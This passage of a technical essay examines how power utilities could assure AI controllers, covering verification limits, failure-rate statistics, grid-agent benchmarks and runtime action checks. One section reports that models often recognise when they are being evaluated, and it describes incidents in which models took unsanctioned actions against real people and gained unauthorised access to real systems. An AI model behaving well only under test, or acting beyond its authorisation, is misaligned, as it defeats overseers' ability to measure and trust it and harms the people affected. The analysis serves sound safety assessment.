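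Records of past decisions don't show the right action for every case either. Donnot and colleagues searched six months of records from the French grid for switching actions that had prevented an overload. They first simulated what would have happened if operators had left the grid's layout unchanged, and found 81,476 cases with an overloaded line. They could find a recorded change at a single substation that would have solved the problem in only 17,587 of these cases, or 22 percent. Even so, the records contained 3,266 different remedies.

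The researchers assumed that operators had made the best decisions possible with the information they had. This assumption is reasonable for getting training data, but a warrant also has to account for the possibility that the operators were wrong.

### What counts as a failed component

For the fourth part of the warrant, engineers can study the loss of one component at a time, as they do for a relay scheme. An AI system's components include its computer, its network connection and its tools, such as the frozen program in the example.

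But the AI might wrongly rely on the maintenance log and close line B while all the equipment is working. Engineers would then have no broken part to remove from the simulation and no obvious backup to install. A second copy of the same model would probably make the same mistake, like a backup relay with the same wrong setting.

The test for inadvertent operation is easier to adapt because engineers don't need to predict what the AI will do. They can assume it takes any action within its authority at the worst possible moment, then simulate the result. If the AI can open only one of five lines, there are five cases to simulate for each operating point.

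The number of cases to study grows quickly with the AI's authority. Donnot and colleagues count more than 30,000 breakers that the French operator can control. At one second per case, simulating the operation of each breaker once would take about eight hours, and simulating every possible pair would take 14 years.

### Looking for an equivalent of frequency

It would be very useful to have a short set of measurements that could summarize every situation an AI might face, as frequency does for load shedding.

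No formula that uses only electrical measurements can determine whether it is safe to close a line. Every flow, voltage and frequency could be identical on two afternoons, even though the crew working on line B has left on one and is still there on the other. Closing the line would be sensible on the first afternoon but could be fatal on the second.

The AI's confidence is another candidate, but it fails in the same example. The log entry is wrong, but it is clear and specific enough that the AI might be very confident.

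Researchers have also tried to turn text into a short set of numbers. In one group of problems described by Ladner and colleagues, a language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the result. The researchers reword a sentence in many ways, draw a box around the resulting points, and try to prove that the small network gives the same answer throughout the box. *Beyond Red-Teaming* checks filters that block harmful requests in a similar way.

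These proofs cover infinitely many points, but they start after the language model has converted the text. They do not show that every sentence inside the box means the same thing, or that every rewording of the original falls inside it. For example, a message with "can't" might land very close to one with "can".

Physical measurements are more useful for judging what an action would do. The flow on line C affects the result in the same way whether the AI chose the action because of a log entry, a message or a mistake, so a separate program could check that flow before the action runs.

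### Proofs about language models

A proof about the AI itself would remove the need to find such measurements, but present methods are far from able to handle a large language model. The transformers (the type of network behind language models) in Ladner and colleagues' competition included two image classifiers that their designers deliberately kept small, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The largest network of any type in the competition had 138 million parameters, while large language models can have hundreds of billions.

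*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a proof at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The proof covers one task, closing quotation marks, on a stated set of inputs. It applies to a specially constructed version of the model, not to the mechanism the original learned, and the researchers found a counterexample outside the stated inputs.

These limits may not last. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* predicts that researchers will be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. AI may also help write much better verification programs, as the competition's runner-up suggests.

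Better programs would still need a precise statement to prove. In the two-town example, the statement was that the setting never exceeds 150 megawatts. For the control room, an engineer might want to prove that the AI never closes a line while a crew is working on it. But the AI's inputs can be identical whether the log is correct or out of date. If the AI ever closes a line based on the log, no proof can guarantee the crew's safety.

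The engineer could instead try to prove that the AI never closes a line unless the crew leader has sent a confirmation. The condition depends only on the AI's inputs, so this is at least the right kind of statement to prove. The engineer would still have to define which of all possible messages count as a confirmation.

### Restricting the inputs and tools

The simplest way to define a confirmation is to replace free text with a form. The crew leader would select a line and mark it "clear" or "not clear". The neighbour would choose from a few amounts of power. Tools would reject any result more than a few minutes old.

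Suppose each form concerns one of 20 lines and allows four states for that line, three ages for the log entry, five sizes of offer from the neighbour and four conditions of the contingency program. That gives 4,800 combinations, or 480,000 cases across 100 operating points. If each case takes one minute to simulate, 1,000 computers could finish in eight hours.

Most of the four-part warrant then becomes possible, but the AI can no longer use information the form has no field for, such as a neighbour's warning that a breaker has been sticking and that the offer depends on it. The form also can't describe a kind of emergency its designers never imagined, and handling those was the main reason to use a general-purpose AI. For the remaining task, a table of rules or a small neural network would probably work as well and be easier to verify.

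A utility could keep some of the flexibility by having a language model read the messages and fill in the form, while a fixed scheme chooses the action. Engineers could study the fixed scheme thoroughly. But if the language model misread a message from the crew and marked line B as "clear", the scheme would close the line, as it was designed to.

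## Estimating failure rates by testing without a list

A utility that can't list or prove what an AI will do can still estimate how often it fails by testing it in emergencies and counting the failures. This doesn't require understanding how the AI works, but the tests have to be a large random sample of the situations the AI will meet in use.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose an AI fails on a fraction p of demands on the system, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 percent, a clean record would be surprising, so engineers who see one can reject that value of p with 95 percent confidence. The highest value they can't reject is the one for which

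(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the ceiling on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Ceiling on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so a utility that planned for one failure would need about 4,700 trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. If the developer corrects the fault, the count of trials starts again because the corrected AI is a different system.

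A system that meets the target can also fail the test. An AI that fails once in 2,000 demands has half the failure rate of a 1 in 1,000 target, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At one failure in 10,000 demands, the chance is 74 percent.

The target failure rate need not be extremely low. In the earlier example, hidden faults disabled both copies of a remedial action scheme about 0.12 percent of the time. About 2,500 trials without a failure would show that an AI fails no more often than that.

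A low rate of inadvertent operation is harder to demonstrate because the AI has so many opportunities to act by mistake. If it decides once a minute whether to act, it makes about 526,000 decisions a year. Showing that it acts wrongly less than once in ten years would take nearly 16 million trials.

Computers can run this many trials. If each trial took one minute, 1,000 computers would finish 300,000 trials in five hours and 16 million in 11 days. If human instructors played the crews and neighbouring operators, 300,000 trials would take 60 years at 20 scenarios a day.

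### Very low failure rates

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through this problem for aircraft controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The usual target was around one failure in a billion hours. Showing directly that software meets this target takes three billion hours of running without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software and 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

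They also rejected two shortcuts. Developers can correct faults as they find them and extrapolate the falling failure rate, but reaching such a low rate this way still takes far too much testing. Developers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and choose the output by vote. If each version failed independently, the chance of a joint failure would be tiny. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), 27 separately written versions of one program failed together far more often than independent versions would. Engineers would therefore have to measure the joint failure rate, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

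Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* using Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief in each possible failure rate and updates it as results arrive. An assessor who starts with no useful knowledge and sees a year without a failure should give only about even odds of another year without one. To become confident of a very low rate after a short test, the assessor must have been nearly confident of it already. They also considered other evidence, such as a careful development process, but judged that it could not supply enough additional confidence.

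Later researchers accepted this arithmetic but tried to make careful use of what the assessor already knows. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed an approach now called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors can rarely say how strongly they believe in every possible failure rate, but they may be able to defend one statement, such as "I am 90 percent confident that this system fails at most once in 10,000 demands". The method uses the least favourable set of beliefs that fits the statement.

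Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence, ε the failure rate it refers to, and b the less demanding target that the utility needs. In the worst case, a system that meets the statement has a failure rate of exactly ε, and one that doesn't has a rate just above b. After n clean trials, confidence that the system meets the target is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

When ε is 1 in 10,000 and b is 1 in 1,000, the number of failure-free trials needed for 95 percent confidence depends heavily on θ.

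| Prior confidence | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 70% | 2,330 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Prior evidence can cut the 3,000 trials by nearly three-quarters if it is strong, but doesn't reduce them at all if it is weak. For a relay with fixed logic, an assessor could point to the inspected design and the record of thousands of similar devices. It is much less clear what would justify 90 percent confidence in an AI that reads free text. Formal proof could help with small components, and the record of an earlier version could help if the assessor can argue that the new version is no worse. The assessor can't use the same test results both to form the prior and to update it.

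### Trials that resemble real emergencies

The figures so far hold only if the trials resemble real use. Real emergencies would be the ideal trials, but there are too few of them. An AI that had to act five times a year would take 600 years to face 3,000 demands. A hundred utilities using the same AI could pool their records and finish in six years, but their grids and procedures differ, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

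A utility could also feed the AI live data and record what it would have done, without letting it control anything. One decision every five minutes gives about 105,000 a year, but most would nearly repeat the one before because the grid hardly changes in five minutes. If the decisions were independent, a year without a false action would show a rate below about 1 in 35,000. Counting each day as a single trial raises that limit to about 1 in 120. The record would also contain few emergencies.

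Most emergencies would therefore have to come from a simulator, and its designers would choose what can go wrong and how often. Instead of a list of situations they write a recipe for generating them, which can have the same gaps. Suppose a fraction q of real emergencies is of a kind the simulator never produces. The AI might fail in all of them, so the ceiling becomes roughly

q + 3/n.

If q, the share of real situations that the simulator can't produce, is 1 percent, then even after a million trials without a failure we can conclude only that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 100. The trials can't be used to measure q, because they contain none of the missing situations. Before April 2025, a simulator of European grid emergencies would probably not have produced a blackout caused by high voltage.

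The simulator can also produce situations in the wrong proportions. Suppose outdated maintenance logs play a part in one simulated emergency in 100 but one real emergency in ten. Any failures they cause will be ten times as common in use as in the trials. In general, if no situation is more than k times as common in use as in the trials, the real failure rate is at most k times the rate in the trials. If k is 10, showing that the real rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure.

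### Tests of agents on grid tasks

Researchers have begun to test agents, meaning language models that work through a task by calling tools, on power engineering. These tests are small, mostly cover engineering studies, and were meant to compare systems rather than to license one.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) reports the best scores. The benchmark has 41 types of task, from setting relays to restoring supply after a fault, and a program checks whether each answer respects the physical limits. In June 2026, two of the three agents in the main comparison, one of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gave acceptable answers to all 41 newly generated cases. By the formula for records with no failures, each agent's failure rate could still be as high as 7 percent. The grids had only a few buses, and each agent tried each case once.

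Trashchenkov also ran four other models through two harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. One model, GLM-4.6, scored 0.78 in one harness and 0.44 in the other. A failure rate therefore applies to the model and harness together, so a utility that changed the harness would have to test again even if it kept the same model.

Searching for dangerous contingencies was harder. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) used a 39-bus grid with 46 lines and transformers, which gives 1,035 possible double outages. At each of eight operating points, an agent could simulate 80 of these outages and had to report the 20 worst. GPT-5.5 found 30 percent of the worst 20 on average, with large differences between operating points. Simulating the outages of the most heavily loaded equipment found 52 percent, and random choice found 8 percent. All the agents had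 a tool that provided this loading-based ranking. They also had a tool for reducing the overloads, which none of the language models used.

Agents do much better when a conventional program does the calculation. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) compared language models with and without access to a power-flow program. On a 118-bus grid, Claude Opus 4.7 without the program misjudged the flow on each line by 68 megawatts on average. With the program, the error was below 0.002 megawatts.

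Choosing a remedy remained difficult even with accurate numbers. Rojas and colleagues gave another agent 39 scenarios, nearly all with a problem such as an overloaded line. The agent could try a remedy, simulate the result and try again. It fully repaired 17: eight of 13 on a 14-bus grid, six of 13 on a 30-bus grid, and three of 13 on a 57-bus grid. With a single attempt and no simulator, the model repaired three of the 39. The agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current one would probably do better. Still, the decline with grid size is a reason not to extrapolate from small test grids to a national one.

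*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) tested an agent that assesses requests to connect new equipment. The agent chose the right tool in 42 of 50 scenarios and passed 49 of 56 in a separate set. It also adds lessons from its past failures to its own instructions. These lessons may well improve it, but each one changes the system under test, so earlier successes don't automatically count towards the new version's record.

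*PowerBench* (2026) found that agents did reasonably well on tasks about one device but struggled when they had to analyse several. Many of their failures came after they had found the evidence they needed. This is worrying if an AI has to compare a maintenance log, a message and a frozen screen.

None of these tests put an agent in charge of a fast-moving emergency with unreliable messages, though *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) adds dynamic studies, in which the grid's state changes from moment to moment.

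### Copies and repeats that fail together

Researchers often run an agent several times on each case. Rojas and colleagues did this with an agent that schedules electric-car charging. On 20 days of real data, with five runs for each day, it matched the answer of a conventional optimisation program every time. If all 100 runs were independent, the ceiling on its failure rate would be 3 percent. But an agent that succeeds once on a day's data is likely to succeed again on the same data. If the five runs always succeed or fail together, there are only 20 independent trials, and the ceiling is 14 percent.

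The same thing happens when a simulator produces many variants of a few scenarios. A common approximation for the number of independent trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of variants of each scenario and r is the correlation between their results. Suppose a utility runs 3,000 trials, made up of 100 variants of each of 30 scenarios. With r at only 0.1, they are worth about 275 independent trials, and the ceiling rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90.

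Shared faults also limit how much a second AI can add as a backup. If two AIs each fail on one in 1,000 demands and share a tenth of their failures, they fail together on about one demand in 10,000, rather than the one in a million expected if their failures were independent. Two copies of the same model would probably share far more than a tenth.

Models from different companies share faults too. *CogGym* (2026) compares models' judgements with people's across many psychology experiments. It found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed or fail at matching people on the same experiments. Those experiments are far from grid control, but Trashchenkov found a similar case in power engineering, where all three agents in the main comparison failed one storage-scheduling task in the same way. A utility using two models would therefore have to test them together, as with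 the separately written programs. Showing that their joint failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials with no joint failure.

The program that marks the answers can also share a fault with the program that checks it. In one of Trashchenkov's cases, all three agents correctly identified which section of a network had failed, but the marking program rejected their answer. Its model of fault indicators had an error, and the checking program contained the same error because both relied on the same code. This error made the agents look worse. An error that made the marking program accept a dangerous action would be harder to notice, because the record would show no failure.

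### Single tries and consistent success

A model that solves a problem once may fail the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measures how often this happens on easy questions. The researchers wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants and gave them to 18 models. The questions involve skills such as counting objects in a picture or following simple rules.

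The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they got at least one answer right in every group. But when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group, their average fell to 86 percent. Among all 18 models, the gap between occasional and consistent success ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

Single-try accuracy more closely matches the failure rate per demand on the system, while consistency helps show whether failures are random or tied to particular situations. An AI that fails at random on 3 percent of tries, whatever the situation, has the same failure rate as one that always fails in 3 percent of situations and never in the rest, but asking several times and taking a majority vote would help only with the random failures. The best models' failures were at least partly intermittent, so a utility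 would need to repeat each scenario as well as write many different ones.

These percentages don't predict how often the models would fail on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had already answered wrongly, which makes the set harder for models than a random sample. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. An AI that reads control-room screens would face this weakness, though a utility could avoid some of it by sending the measurements as numbers.

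### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a relay, a language model might respond differently when it is being tested, because its input can reveal that the situation is artificial.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that models covertly broke rules less often when they were aware of being tested.

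Suppose an AI recognises 90 percent of the emergencies in a grid simulator as tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean trials are evidence of how it would behave in real use, and the ceiling on its failure rate rises to 1 in 100. The testers would not know which trials those were or how many there were.

A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it is to tell why a model behaves better in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 taking actions against real people during a cybersecurity test. AISI and Anthropic both later found that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether the cause was better training or recognition of the test. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but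 one that depends on recognising the test might not.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real environment as a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

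An AI could also mistake a real grid emergency for a test, because emergencies are rare and dramatic, much like test scenarios. It might then accept risks it would otherwise avoid. Telling the AI that the emergency is real might not help if its test scenarios included the same statement.

These incidents also show how hard it is to estimate a failure rate from a record. Anthropic's first review, in July, covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). That is about one run in 23,500. But all the incidents came from tests that one partner built, so the rate in those tests must have been higher. If only 600 runs had given a model a comparable opportunity, the rate among them would have been 1 percent.

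The first review also missed some transcripts, and these contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then examined. Anthropic found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Dividing four incidents by 481 million would give a misleading rate, because Claude did not examine the 98 percent of transcripts that the scan left unflagged. Using Claude makes it practical to search so much text, but it may overlook the same things as the models it reviews.

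Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of the AISI test, in which internet access was deliberate. That rate is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 36 percent. It is nearly 5,000 times the rate in the July review, but the ratio is not meaningful because the two figures cover different models, tasks and kinds of misconduct. Both come from cybersecurity tests of one company's models, so a utility would have no reason to expect either to be the right failure rate for a control room.

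### Forecasting failures that testing has not produced

Some researchers try to estimate the rate of rare failures without waiting for them to happen. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin with the fact that a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can produce a good answer on most tries and a bad one occasionally. Each input therefore has its own probability of failure, which can be far above zero even if every answer in the test was fine.

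The method estimates this probability for each test input, ranks the inputs, and measures how fast the probability rises towards the worst ones. It then extends that trend to inputs too rare to have appeared in the test. It relies on extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a 100-year flood from a few decades of records.

Suppose a utility tests 1,000 situations. The tenth-worst has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as situations become ten times rarer. In the form of the theory that Jones and colleagues use, it keeps shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

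| How rare the situation is | Exponent | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% |

The first two rows come from the test, and the rest are forecasts. Running each of the 1,000 situations once would almost certainly have produced no failures and no sign of a situation with a 6.5 percent chance of failure. A real forecast would fit the trend to more than two points.

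Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of inputs. In one experiment, they predicted well how often a model's probability of producing a particular word would cross a threshold that no test input had crossed. A rival method, which instead assumed a log-normal distribution, gave extreme underestimates. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution beyond the range the test reached.

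The probability of failure on an individual input is also hard to measure. If the failure is one exact piece of text, engineers can calculate its probability from the model's word probabilities. But an AI can describe or carry out a dangerous switching action in many ways, and with ordinary sampling it takes about 300,000 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 failure at least once.

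*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces this number with importance sampling. The researchers steer a copy of the model towards the bad behaviour, so that it appears often, and then correct for the steering. The estimate is the average over all samples of

(1 if the output is bad, otherwise 0) × (its probability from the original model / its probability from the steered copy).

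Suppose 400 of 1,000 steered outputs are bad, and the original model was on average 40,000 times less likely to produce each one. The estimated failure probability is then 0.4 / 40,000, or one in 100,000, and the estimate requires 1,000 samples instead of 300,000. It can be too low if the steered copy rarely produces some kind of bad output that the original model would produce.

Importance sampling reduces the computation needed for the measurements, but forecasting still requires an assumption about future inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* points out that the method of Jones and colleagues needs the distribution of inputs after deployment. A company whose chatbot has millions of users can sample recent conversations and expect future ones to be similar. A utility has far fewer emergencies to sample, and new equipment keeps changing the kinds it will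 face.

The trend can also miss a sudden failure. In the earlier control-room example, line B's maintenance log wrongly listed the line as ready for service. Suppose the AI almost always closes a line when the log lists it as ready and no other record contradicts the log. If every log in the test was accurate, closing the line was always the right action, and the AI's probability of taking a dangerous action was close to zero in all 1,000 situations. The fitted trend would predict that this probability stays close to zero, but it would be close to one with line B's outdated log.

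## Limiting the actions and simulating each one before it runs

An AI that misreads a maintenance log does no physical harm until one of its commands reaches a breaker. A utility can approve a short list of actions and a test that each proposed action must pass before it runs, instead of trying to foresee every situation the AI might meet.

Engineers then need to know less in advance. An offline study has to cover a range of operating points and a list of contingencies. A runtime check takes the operating point from current measurements and the action from the AI's proposal, so engineers only have to list the contingencies. They don't have to predict what the AI will propose, or why. But the measurements have to be right, and the calculation has to finish while the action is still useful.

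### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published the idea in 2001, long before language models, and it became known as the simplex architecture. It pairs two controllers. According to Crenshaw's (2008) dissertation, written under Sha, this lets the system keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this approach with sorting a list. Engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A small program then checks that the list is in order, which takes much less work than sorting it. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list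 is therefore always correct, even if a person replaces the fast program.

Judging whether a command to a machine is correct is harder. Sha checks only whether the command would keep the machine in a state that the simple controller can handle. If it would, the command goes ahead, even though a better one may exist. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal control software is complex, but it should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler backup can manage. The backup uses control laws from the older 747.

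The design is attractive for a general-purpose AI because engineers don't have to verify the complex part itself. They still have to verify that the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part runs in time and works despite the faults it is meant to withstand.

No single simple controller can rescue a grid from every state. Grids rely on relays, load shedding, remedial action schemes and human operators, which together usually prevent a collapse but failed to in Spain and Portugal in 2025. A grid also has to keep running, whereas many machines can stop safely when their controller fails.

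### The checks that control rooms already run

Operators already simulate the next contingency from the current state of the grid. A program called a state estimator estimates the grid's flows and voltages from thousands of measurements. Real-time contingency analysis then simulates the loss of each listed component in turn and calculates where flows and voltages would settle.

The Texas operator, ERCOT, runs this analysis every five minutes (*Maintaining grid security*, 2016). Its current operating manual (ERCOT, 2026) also calls for staff to rerun it after any major change in which lines are connected. NERC requires an assessment only every 30 minutes, but *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) reports that most utilities do one every five, which leaves time for repairs if a program fails. In the western grid, one run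 can cover more than 9,000 contingencies.

Operators also use these tools for something like a runtime check. Before carrying out a plan, they can save a snapshot of the grid, simulate the steps on it, and test the result against other contingencies. They then submit the plan to the reliability coordinator for approval.

Checking that generators stay in step takes longer. ERCOT assesses stability every ten minutes (Madam, 2025, *Online Stability Assessment at ERCOT*). The assessment covers combinations of unplanned outages that would otherwise need a new offline study. Wang (2015), in *Ensuring the Operational Security of Power Grids Using On-Line Dynamic Security Assessment*, reports that online assessments elsewhere have found problems that nobody had studied offline. Wang's employer sells this kind of software, but the result is unsurprising because an online study starts from the grid's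 current state.

Some utilities let the results change what a RAS will do. Every four minutes, online simulations at BC Hydro in Canada update the tables that set how much generation to trip, according to Wang. *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* describes controllers at the Jim Bridger plant that recalculate up to 64 arming levels every 200 milliseconds, using coefficients that engineers worked out offline. Fixed programs do the calculations in both cases, so these are precedents for checking actions but not for having an AI propose them.

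A runtime check that used these tools would also have their gaps. Anderson and colleagues point out that contingency analysis assumes the grid reaches its new state without losing stability, compares the result only with preset limits, and generally doesn't simulate a cascade. It can also miss a RAS that a brief dip in voltage would trigger. ERCOT's stability tool covers more of this, but Madam says that some solar, wind and battery plants still have no suitable model.

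### From proposal to action

In the earlier control-room example, line A has tripped, line B is out for repairs, and line C carries 560 megawatts into the city. Line C's normal rating is 500 megawatts, and it can carry 600 for 15 minutes. Suppose a gas-fired power station in the city produces another 100 megawatts, so the city's total demand is 660. The AI proposes raising the station's output by 80 megawatts.

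1. The AI fills in a fixed form that names the equipment and the change. The checking program rejects anything outside the approved list, such as an unknown generator or a change of more than 100 megawatts.
2. The program fetches the latest state estimate and stops if it is more than a minute old.
3. It calculates the flows and voltages after the change. Line C drops to 480 megawatts, which is below its normal rating.
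4. It removes each listed component in turn and calculates again. If the power station trips, line C has to carry all 660 megawatts, which is 60 above its emergency rating. If line C trips, most of the city loses power.
5. It releases the action, blocks it, or sends it to a person.

Both problems found in step 4 exist whether or not the AI acts, because the grid has been unable to withstand another loss since line A tripped. They therefore don't justify blocking the proposal. If the program enforced the N-1 rule, it would block every proposal except closing line B, which is the only action that could kill someone.

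A better rule compares each proposed action with doing nothing. The program releases an action if it would cause no new violation and make no existing one worse, but refers any action that would cut off customers to a person.

| Proposal | Flow on line C afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the station's output by 80 MW | 480 MW | Release |
| Lower the station's output by 50 MW | 610 MW | Block: above the emergency rating |
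| Disconnect 60 MW of customers | 500 MW | Ask a person |
| Close line B | 280 MW | Release |

The last decision, to close line B, is still wrong. It passes every electrical test because the simulated grid contains no repair crew. The program also needs the rule about the crew leader's confirmation, and it must receive that rule directly rather than through the AI, which could misread it.

### How long the check may take

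If the power station can add 10 megawatts a minute, the 80 megawatts take eight minutes. A full round of contingency analysis might take another five, which leaves two minutes before line C reaches its time limit. If the program blocks the AI's first proposal and has to check a second, the relief arrives after 18 minutes, three minutes too late.

The utility could save time by checking fewer contingencies. A system that solves 9,000 cases in five minutes could solve the 300 most relevant to the city in ten seconds. Simulating how generators swing takes longer. Wang reports that Britain's operator could process 2,000 contingencies in 15 minutes with 40 processor cores, and at that rate 300 would take a little over two minutes. It would probably take less time now, because computers have improved since 2015. Either check would leave enough time for a second attempt.

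Many automatic actions allow far less time. For some short circuits near Jim Bridger, the coal units must trip within five cycles, or 83 milliseconds, and the wind farms within eight cycles. Hydro-Québec's largest scheme has 180 milliseconds to disconnect generation, according to PAC World. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026), a fairly small language model took an average of 1.9 seconds to handle a control-room request. By then the generators would have fallen out of step, even if the check took no time.

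An AI could still influence these actions by changing settings in advance, as BC Hydro's simulations do. The AI would propose a new arming table, the checking program would spend a few minutes testing it, and a conventional controller would do the tripping.

### A check with the wrong line ratings

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a runtime check for language-model agents and tests it on a simulated 14-bus grid. The agent can propose changing a generator's output, opening a line, disconnecting some load, or doing nothing. The check simulates the proposed action with a DC power flow. It releases the action only if the whole grid stays connected, lines and generators stay within their ratings, and the disconnected load stays within a set allowance. Otherwise it leaves the grid as it is, lists the limits the action would break, and alerts a person or another approved controller.

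The test used a random generator, not a language model, to stand in for an AI misled by malicious text. The generator proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 trials. The check blocked all of them, while a filter that looked for suspicious wording let 210 through. The check took a median of 0.18 milliseconds, but it would take longer on a real grid.

The same grid model was used to determine which actions were unsafe and which ones to release, so only a programming error could have produced a result other than zero. Rafy presents the zero only as evidence that the program follows its own rule. The more useful experiment made the real grid differ from the model. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that the check released.

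| Size of the error | Demand measurements off by up to this much | Real line ratings lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in measured demand do less damage than errors in line ratings because some measurements are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The rating errors are all in the same direction, as can happen on a hot day with little wind, which reduces what every line in a region can safely carry.

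A safety margin would help. If ratings might be 20 percent too high, the program could treat a 600-megawatt line as a 480-megawatt one. But when the rating is correct, the margin would block every action that puts between 480 and 600 megawatts on the line, including some the grid may need.

Rafy's check is simpler than the one in the control-room example. It doesn't simulate further contingencies or check voltage and stability. It also blocks any action that leaves a limit violated, even if the action reduces the violation. If it used line C's normal rating, it would block disconnecting 40 megawatts because the line would still be over that rating at 520 megawatts, so the line would stay at 560.

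### Wrong records and independent meters

A check may also fail because it relies on the same wrong information as the AI. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, studied this problem on a simulated 123-bus distribution feeder, a local network that carries power from a substation to customers. The feeder had 26 solar installations with limits on how much power they could export. Each of the 1,654 requests was to relax some of these limits, which would raise the voltage. A request was unsafe if it would leave the voltage more than 5 percent above normal.

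Xia used one model to represent the real feeder and gave the check a second model, built from the utility's records. With accurate records, the check approved 3 percent of the unsafe requests and rejected 3 percent of the safe ones. Xia then put errors into the records. The table shows how many unsafe requests the check approved with these errors, with and without extra evidence from customers' meters.

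| Error in the records | Ordinary check | With meter readings and a trial step |
|---|---|---|
| A solar unit listed on the wrong one of three phases | 42% | 12% |
| A line with more impedance than recorded | 24% | 10% |
| A solar unit's voltage control off but listed as on | 12% | 3% |
| A voltage regulator's position reported one step low | 14% | 1% |

The improved check reads up to four meters near the places where the voltage should rise most. It adds the predicted rise to each meter's reading instead of to the state estimator's figure. If the totals are acceptable, it applies a quarter or half of the requested change and compares the change in the readings with the prediction. Wrong phase labels remain the hardest error to catch because the program also uses those labels to determine which phase each meter is on.

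Larger errors caused a different problem. When the records showed a section of the feeder connected to the wrong place, the ordinary check's data screening detected that the measurements didn't match the records. The check rejected every request, safe or unsafe, and would have kept doing so until someone corrected the records.

Deliberately falsified measurements defeated the ordinary check much more often than honest mistakes did, and independent readings stopped most of those approvals too.

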